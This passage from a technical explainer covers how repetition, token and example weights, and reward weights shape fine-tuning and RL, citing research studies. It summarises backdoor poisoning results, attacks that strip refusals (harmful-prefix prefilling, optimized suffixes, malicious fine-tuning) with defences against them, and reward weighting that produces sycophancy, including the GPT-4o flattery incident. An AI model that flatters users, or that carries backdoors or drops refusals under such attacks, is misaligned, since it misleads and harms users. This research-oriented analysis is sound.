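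Repeating data to shape behavior can lead a model to memorize the examples instead of learning the behavior they demonstrate. A model that has seen the Canberra correction 17 times may recite it perfectly and still fail to correct a wrong drug dose.

### When does the count matter more than the share?

One kind of behavior doesn't need more examples when a developer lengthens a training run, though developers usually expect to add examples in proportion to keep their share constant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor stayed nearly the same, even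 though the largest dataset was 43 times the size of the smallest. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

This seems to contradict the experiments with invented biographies, in which small models learned almost nothing from a source that fell below a threshold share of the training data, even with heavy repetition. The most likely explanation is that the two tasks require learning different things. The biographies contained facts about hundreds of thousands of people, which competed with web text for the model's limited capacity. A backdoor is a single rule, and ordinary text doesn't contradict it because the trigger never appears there.

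On this account, the examples' share of the data matters when they compete with the rest of it, either for capacity or by giving a different answer to similar prompts, and otherwise their number matters. If no user in the 900 ordinary dialogues says anything false, adding another 9,000 like them may weaken the corrections very little. Likewise, adding good data may do little to weaken bad examples that it does not compete with, since it lowers their share but not their number.

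### Many passes over a few long solutions

In SFT on reasoning, training on a few examples many times can work better than training on many examples once. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on long worked solutions written by other models in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, each on one example. The scores are average accuracies on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

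| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The gains stopped once a model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions, and the two Qwen models then got worse. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training at that point. Held-out loss would have been a misleading stopping signal, because it rose substantially while Olmo3-7B's scores improved. These models were badly overfitted by the standard of the pretraining studies.

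Much of the improvement came from models finishing their answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses within the length limit after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished response has no final answer to score. Training on solutions that reached a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. Both results suggest that the models were learning to carry out long solutions using knowledge they already had. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough, which would also fit this explanation.

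New examples still help if the number of passes stays the same. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three runs that each trained a 14-billion-parameter model on long mathematics solutions for 640 updates. Eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the 2024 AIME, and one pass over 20,000 gave 48.0%. Eight passes over all 20,000 gave the highest score, 66.0%, but that run used eight times as many examples per update. The three runs ranked in the same order on programming, which was not in the training data.

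In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues doubled the number of passes to 16. Scores mostly held steady or improved when the learning rate started at its original value and decayed over the run, but they fell on most tests, including mathematics, when the researchers doubled the rate and kept it constant.

Their training on mathematics also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. Training on the same solutions without the long reasoning weakened safety much less.

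## How do weights on examples and tokens change fine-tuning?

Every fine-tuning run weights its examples, even if the developer never chooses a weight, because the training program has to average the losses of many tokens. There are two common ways to do this. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token refusal and a 1,000-token essay. If the program averages over all 1,010 tokens, the refusal gets about 1% of the weight. If it averages within each response first and then across the two responses, the refusal gets half the weight, and each of its tokens counts 100 times as much as a token of the essay.

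*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2025) describes the conventional SFT loss as an average over all response tokens, which gives long responses more weight. The developer's 1,000 dialogues were all about equally long, but real corrections may be short. If each correction had 50 response tokens and each ordinary reply had 450, the corrections would have 1.2% of the weight instead of 10%. They would need a weight of nine to get back to 10%. Averaging by example avoids this, but then a few words in a very short reply can dominate a batch. Developers face the same choice in reinforcement learning, where it also affects how long responses become.

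Averaging the loss over tokens gives longer examples more weight, and any deliberate weight is applied on top of that. *Features as Rewards* (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to correct or retract its own false claims. It multiplied the loss on retractions by 0.65 to keep the two behaviors in balance, reusing a multiplier from its reinforcement learning run. If retractions are shorter than corrections, averaging over tokens would reduce their influence further. The fine-tuned model did better than the original model but worse than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

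### Weights on the prompt

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers usually mask the prompt so that its tokens don't count toward the loss, partly because the model might otherwise memorize it. Developers can also give prompt tokens a fractional weight. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) reports that OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for this weight, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024.

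In one study, researchers trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten prompt weights (the loss weight on each prompt token), two base models and three datasets. The prompt weight had no detectable effect on the two datasets whose responses were longer than their prompts. It did have an effect on the third, where prompts averaged 179 tokens and responses 15. The fitted curve for overall performance on that dataset peaked at a prompt weight of 0.24. Even at that weight, prompts receive about three-quarters of the total loss weight because they are so much longer than the responses.

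The gain was under two percentage points on multiple-choice and short-answer tests but about 20 on tests of long answers, where scores were highest with a prompt weight near one. This may be because Huerta-Enochian and Ko made the third dataset by reversing long-answer examples, so that the model had to predict the original prompt from the answer. The new prompts therefore contained the long answers, and training on them would teach the model to write such answers.

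Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights on both prompt and response tokens, training 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The best pair of weights beat the conventional loss by a relative 6.55% on average, but the gain was under 3% in more than half of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the gain is probably luck, because this compares the best of 35 settings with one fixed setting on the same tests.

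Their counts give another reason for doubt. In at least 14 of 75 comparisons, the best run masked the prompt and gave the response a weight below one. With the prompt masked, that weight only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, which Adam nearly cancels. If these runs used Adam or a close relative, as most fine-tuning does, those wins are probably little evidence that the lower weight helped.

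In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), keeping the loss on prompts raised the average score only from 38.7 to 39.4. For the developer with the corrections, putting weight on the prompts also has a drawback. Because the prompts contain the false statements, the model would be trained to write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, though only in the user's role.

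### Training on the useful tokens

A developer can also mask individual tokens. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, did this for Rho-1, a pair of models they trained further on mathematical web pages. They first tracked each token's loss during ordinary training. The loss stayed low for about 51% of tokens, fell noticeably for only 26%, stayed high for 11%, and rose for 12%.

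A high loss can mean that the model has yet to learn a token or that the token is unpredictable. To distinguish these cases, Lin and colleagues trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. They scored each token by its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model. A token in a random username might have a loss of 4 under both models and so score zero. A token in a calculation might have a loss of 4 under the model in training and 1 under the reference model, and so score 3. The model in training processed all the text, but only the highest-scoring 60% or 70% of tokens counted in the loss.

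After 15 billion tokens, Rho-1's token selection raised the average on nine mathematics tests from 21.6% to 38.1% for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for one with 7 billion. Rho-1 had an advantage in this comparison because its reference model had learned from curated text that the ordinary runs didn't use. When Lin and colleagues selected tokens without such text, the average gain was at most 3.3%.

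*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu et al., 2025) found that a much simpler filter can work in SFT. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on worked solutions and masked every token that the model gave a probability below 0.2. The average score on five mathematics tests was 32.0%, compared with 17.0% for the ordinary loss. This filter needs no reference model, but it doesn't distinguish tokens that teach the model something new from noise.

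### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

A gentler version of the filter reduces the weight of improbable tokens instead of removing them. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the correct token.

To choose a token, a language model first computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

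$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and its gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p. Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies this loss by p but treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the size becomes p(1 − p). This is also the size of the gradient of p, so the method maximizes the average probability of the correct token instead of the average log-probability.

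| Probability of the correct token | Ordinary SFT, 1 − p | Dynamic Fine-Tuning, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Under ordinary SFT, a token with a probability of 0.01 affects the update about ten times as much as a token with a probability of 0.9. Under Dynamic Fine-Tuning, it affects the update only about one-ninth as much as the 0.9 token, and no more than a token with a probability of 0.99.

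Wu and colleagues arrive at the factor p by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. Suppose the model samples its own response y and gets a reward of one if y matches the reference response y*, and zero otherwise. The SFT gradient is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Dividing by the response's probability makes the effective reward huge for responses the model finds unlikely. This has been blamed for unstable training and poor generalization. Multiplying by the probability cancels the division, but in practice this is done token by token, because the probability of a whole response is so small that multiplying by it would leave the model learning almost nothing.

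### A behavior the model does not have yet

If a model almost never objects to false statements, it gives the first word of an objection a low probability. In a simplified case with only two possible tokens and very small gradient descent steps, Dynamic Fine-Tuning takes 19 times as many steps as ordinary SFT to raise the correct token's probability from 1% to 50%, and 128 times as many if the probability starts at 0.1%. The rest of the correction may be easy to predict once the objection has begun, so the model would be trained mostly to finish corrections and would hardly learn to start them.

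Conflicting examples make this worse. For the earlier prompt, where the answer is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, ordinary SFT settles at 30% B. Under Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the push on B's log-odds is proportional to (0.3 − 0.7)q(1 − q), where q is B's current probability. This is always negative, so B's probability falls to 0%. Tripling B's weight changes the first factor to 0.9 − 0.7, and B's probability rises to 100%. If more false statements go unchallenged in the ordinary dialogues than are challenged in the corrections, Dynamic Fine-Tuning could remove objections the model already makes.

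In Wu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.9% to 31.6%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

Li and colleagues tested the equivalent objective, maximizing p, on tasks that varied in how familiar they were to the model. They measured familiarity by the average probability the model gave to training tokens before fine-tuning. The puzzles in the table use words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

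| Task and model | Average probability before training | Score before training | Ordinary SFT | Maximizing p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

The mathematics result replicates, the results in medicine are nearly tied, and the method fails completely on the unfamiliar puzzles. Ordinary SFT also did better on instructions in languages with little training data. A developer can run the same check before choosing a loss, but an average over whole responses could hide the one improbable token that matters, so it would be better to measure the probability of the words that begin the new behavior.

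The reinforcement learning argument also leaves open whether to give more weight to what the model already does well or to what it does poorly. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from a similar rewriting of SFT but weights each example by one minus the model's current chance of success. An example the model solves 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.1, and one it never solves keeps a weight of one. The loss also may not be the cause of SFT's weaker generalization. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT can generalize better than reinforcement learning when it uses a carefully mixed dataset and a matched budget of sampled responses.

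### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, also start from reinforcement learning but derive a different weight. Suppose a reference model generated the data, and curators gave good responses a reward R of one and discarded the rest. Let ρ be a response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. Since ρ is never less than 1 + log ρ,

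$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\rho R] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R\,(1+\log\rho)]$$

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the curated data, so SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the two models agree and loosens as they diverge. For example, when ρ = 3, the bound 1 + log ρ is only 2.1. Importance-weighted SFT multiplies the SFT loss by ρ, which gives a tighter bound.

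*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a per-token version that keeps weights between 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is the model before fine-tuning, every token starts with a weight of one. A token with a starting probability of 0.01 reaches the maximum weight of 1.8 once its probability rises to 0.018, while the weight of a token that starts at 0.9 can't exceed 1.11. Unlike Dynamic Fine-Tuning, this method gives an unlikely token full weight at first, then increases that weight if the model begins to learn the token.

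Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME with importance-weighted SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares this method with its own and reports that the two trained similarly, but importance-weighted SFT ended with lower performance. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) warns that importance weights can be very noisy when the two distributions differ a lot, and anchors them to the base model to keep training stable.

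### Recovery examples and a penalty on the first tokens

Most of these methods aim at better test scores. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) instead aims to make refusals more robust, using both new data and a new loss.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The base version of Llama-2-7B, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. The safety-trained chat version went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when its response began with the first five tokens of one.

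The new safety data consisted of 256 harmful requests with recovery examples, in which a response starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. The harmful beginning was up to 100 tokens long and was left out half of the time. Its tokens carried no loss, so the model learned to refuse after such a beginning but not to write one. Each batch had 16 of these examples and 64 harmless requests with answers from the original model. The safety data therefore made up 20% of the objective through sampling, without a loss weight.

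| Attack on the chat model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The first two attacks resemble the training examples, but the last two do not, so the effect extends beyond the situations seen in training, though it was weaker against the optimized text.

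The new loss addresses a different threat, in which someone fine-tunes the chat model again and removes its refusals. It multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original chat model, and β_t sets the strength of the penalty. Qi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 at the second position but still 0.89 at the twentieth.

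They also combined the two methods. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers after three kinds of malicious fine-tuning. In every run, the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps.

| Malicious fine-tuning data | Neither | Recovery examples | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 89.4% | 51.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| An "absolutely obedient" identity | 44.8% | 37.0% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
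| Backdoor, with its trigger | 80.5% | 83.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |

The penalty works far better against these attacks than the recovery examples do, and adding the examples to the penalty doesn't consistently help. But the penalty protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. A company could enforce it in its own fine-tuning service, while an attacker with a copy of the model could leave it out.

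The penalty needs to be stronger on the first tokens. With β = 0.1 everywhere, fine-tuning on the 100 harmful answers still led to an attack success rate of 86.2%. With β = 2 everywhere, the rate was 0.5%, but the model scored only 2.1% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, compared with 37.4% for the uneven penalty and 41.7% for ordinary SFT.

The gradual start matters too, because every weight is one at first and a few large steps can undo the refusals before the penalty takes effect. With the penalty but no gradual start, the success rate was still 29.1% after training on the harmful answers. On harmless data, the gradual start accounted for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4% under ordinary SFT, 3.8% with the gradual start alone and 3.2% with both the gradual start and the penalty.

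The order of the training data can also make refusals deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), models trained in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

### Upsampling the examples a model learns late

Dynamic Fine-Tuning reduces the influence of what the model finds hard. By contrast, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, showed the model harder examples more often. They argue that models learn simple patterns first, and that this extra exposure to harder examples makes learning more even.

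One study fine-tuned four models with 0.6 billion to 2.7 billion parameters on 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. To find hard examples, the researchers trained a 70-million-parameter model for a third of an epoch and recorded each example's loss at five points. They then sorted the examples into two groups by their loss curves and upsampled the group with the higher average loss, which made up about 38% of the data. Showing each of these examples twice, for instance, would raise their share to 55%.

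Accuracy improved by up to 18% in relative terms with both the AdamW and Muon optimizers. Extra training does not explain the gain, because upsampling the same number of random examples gave about the same result as no upsampling, and upsampling easy ones made the model worse.

This need not contradict the mathematics results for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Upsampling a hard solution strengthens all its tokens, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning changes the balance between tokens within a solution. Even a hard solution can consist mostly of tokens that the larger model predicts well. Solutions in a curated dataset are also less likely than random web text to be hard merely because they are noise. In a dataset with many wrong answers, upsampling hard solutions could also upsample the mistakes.

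Gangavarapu and colleagues also tried new variants of the hard problems. The variants helped less than duplicates, perhaps because only about half of them were hard, but using both worked best. New variants may help more if further training follows. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that SFT on varied data without repetition initially scored 5% lower than SFT on repeated data, but almost 6% higher after reinforcement learning.

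## How do weights in reinforcement learning change behavior?

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, and the reward determines how much weight each one gets. Changing the reward therefore also changes the later training data. If flattering answers get slightly more reward than honest ones, the model flatters more often, so the next batch contains more flattery to reinforce.

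### The RLHF objective and its optimum

The usual RLHF objective combines a reward with a KL penalty, and some developers add a third term:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{pretraining}}[\log \pi_\theta(z)]$$

The KL coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is the ordinary next-token objective on pretraining text z, and γ sets how much that text counts relative to the reward.

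When γ is zero, the best possible model has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so if one response's reward is higher by Δ, the reference model's odds of choosing it over the other are multiplied by e^(Δ/β). A one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

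Suppose the reference model objects to a false statement 1% of the time, and objecting earns one point more than going along.

| β | Factor on the odds | Probability of objecting at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

In SFT on conflicting examples, tripling an answer's weight triples its odds. In reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, adding only 0.11 points to an answer's reward triples its odds, and adding 0.22 points multiplies them by nine.

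The meaning of a one-point difference in reward depends on the reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that a human labeler prefers one to the other. A one-point lead means that labelers would choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would almost never give the lower-scoring response, even though more than a quarter of labelers would prefer it. A coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best in the paper's experiments. At 0.02, the formula gives a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ for a one-point lead, so training presumably stops long before the optimum.

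Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, because only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. A developer who gives every response a bonus when the user has said something false will therefore get no extra corrections.

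Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for mathematics problems, where a program checks the answer. Developers usually add the penalty because a reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data, a problem that a rule-based checker doesn't have. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, however small their lead. The size of the lead then affects only how quickly training reaches this optimum, much as weights do in a classifier that can fit every example.

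### Pretraining text against a larger KL penalty

OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments directly compared adding data with strengthening a penalty. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at following instructions but worse at several standard language tasks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP. The researchers tried to fix this first by mixing pretraining text into the updates (raising γ) and then by strengthening the penalty (raising β).

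Mixing in pretraining text worked better than raising β. At one value of γ, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP recovered with very little loss of reward on held-out prompts. Raising β lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored either score. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model, instead of the model from SFT, gave similar results.

A likely explanation is that the KL penalty applies only to the responses the model writes during reinforcement learning. It can keep those responses close to the reference model's while other abilities decline. It also opposes the reward on the same responses the reward is meant to change. Pretraining text covers many more subjects, and training on it still lets the model learn to answer customers differently.

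The repair was incomplete, as the final models surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but still trailed it on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. The added text made little difference to labelers' preferences overall, although the larger models did slightly worse with it on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. This comparison dates from 2022 and concerns lost abilities, so it doesn't settle whether a KL penalty can stop the effects of narrow training from spreading.

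### What goes into the reward

A reward model's training data is also weighted. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs to compare. The loss averages over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than one with four. The researchers also kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, each response appeared up to eight times, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

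The reward also depends on who does the labeling and what the developer asks of them. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one person judged each comparison. The InstructGPT paper suggests that developers might give more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. OpenAI asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

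Developers often add several rewards together, and a small change in one weight can change which response scores highest. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.4w and 0.7 + 0.9w. They are equal at w = 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above that. The last two columns show how often the optimal model would choose the honest answer if the reference model gave both answers equally often.

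| Weight on approval | Honest total | Flattering total | Honest share, β = 0.1 | Honest share, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 12% | under 0.01% |

When the KL penalty is weak, a small increase in the approval weight can sharply reduce honesty. At β = 0.02, raising the approval weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the share of honest answers from 92% to 8%. This happens even though approval is the smaller part of the reward. At the tipping point, its weight is 0.6 out of a total of 1.6, or 37.5%.

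A reward influences the model only where it scores responses differently, so its influence depends on more than its weight. If the model improves until two answers both score 1.0 on the main reward, a second reward for approval decides between them at any weight above zero. Approval can therefore gain influence during training even if the developer never changes the weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

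On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user ratings sometimes favor more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

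This fits the example above, in which the main reward keeps its weight of one and loses influence only because another term is added to the sum. But OpenAI did not publish the weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so we can't tell from the account how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and it released the update. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against sycophancy because, like the ratings, they measured whether users liked the model, so any bias toward agreeable answers would probably have looked like an improvement.

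### The weight inside DPO

Some methods contain weights that the developer never sets directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal model to read off an implicit reward from the model itself:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

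Each update makes the preferred response y_w more likely and the rejected response y_l less likely. The size of the push is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Both implicit rewards are zero at the start, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. The weight rises toward one if the model comes to favor the rejected response, and falls toward zero as it learns to favor the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could cause the model to degenerate. A plausible reason is that training then keeps pushing down the probability of rejected responses just as hard after the model has learned the right order.

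β controls how soon a pair stops counting. At β = 1, the weight falls to 0.1 once the odds have shifted ninefold toward the preferred response. At β = 0.1, the shift has to be 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. A 200-token response gets there if each of its tokens becomes about 12% more likely and the rejected response stays the same.

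Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives little weight to tokens that have low probability under the model. DPO does the opposite and gives more weight to what the model gets wrong. This helps the model learn a behavior it doesn't have yet, but it also keeps the weight high on pairs that a labeler ranked incorrectly.

Disagreement among labelers limits how far training goes. If 73% of labelers prefer the first of two responses and 27% prefer the second, their opposing effects on training balance when the implicit rewards differ by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If everyone prefers the first response, the difference can keep growing for as long as training lasts. A larger β then slows the drift away from the reference model but doesn't stop it. As in SFT, extra weight on a set of corrections would have a lasting effect where the labels conflict and would mostly speed up early training where they don't.

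### GRPO and the length of wrong answers

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training models to reason. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response with the rest of its group. Response i, with reward r_i and a length of |o_i| tokens, gives each of its tokens a weight of

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

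The second fraction is the advantage. It is positive for responses that did better than the group's average and negative for those that did worse. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by the length and dividing by the standard deviation both distort the objective.

Dividing by length spreads a response's advantage over all its tokens. If one wrong answer has 500 tokens and another has 5,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty. Among correct answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and traces much of it to training on incorrect responses. In its experiments with a simpler method, a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses.

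DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, wrote longer responses as training went on. Many people took this as a sign that the model was developing reasoning skills such as self-reflection. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of the increase in length. They also found that the base model reflected on its answers before any reinforcement learning, and that more frequent self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

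Popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, also divided by length, although the algorithm's formula does not. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining code, where every row of text has the same number of tokens, so dividing by length only rescales the loss.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight responses, where a correct answer gets a reward of one and a wrong answer gets zero.

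| Correct answers in the group | Correct answer, mean subtracted only | Correct answer, GRPO | Wrong answer, mean subtracted only | Wrong answer, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.88 | 2.65 | −0.13 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.88 | −2.65 |

GRPO divides the advantages on each question by the standard deviation of the rewards, which triples them on a question that the model gets right once in eight attempts but only doubles them on one that it gets right half the time. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain weight relative to those in between. With large groups, this changes the objective. Subtracting the mean alone trains the model to maximize the success rate p, averaged over questions. Dividing by the standard deviation as well trains it to maximize the average of 2 arcsin(√p). Under that objective, improving from 1% to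 11% on one question counts 2.4 times as much as improving from 45% to 55% on another. A developer might want this emphasis, but would do better to choose it deliberately.

The division also cancels the scale of the reward. If a correction earns ten points instead of one and nothing else affects the reward, both the numerator and the standard deviation grow tenfold, and the advantages stay the same. A larger reward for corrections matters only when it is added to other rewards or balanced against a separate KL penalty. To give prompts with false statements more influence as a group, the developer would have to sample them more often or multiply their loss after the normalization.

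Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions and keeps only the subtraction of the mean. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing longer during training, which saved tokens while maintaining reasoning performance. A 7-billion-parameter base model trained with it reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours on eight processors. That score reflects the whole recipe, including the model, questions and prompt format, not just the correction. Developers who want shorter answers can still add a length penalty to the reward, where its weight is visible. *Part I* (2025) lists this penalty among common techniques.

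### Prompts that teach nothing

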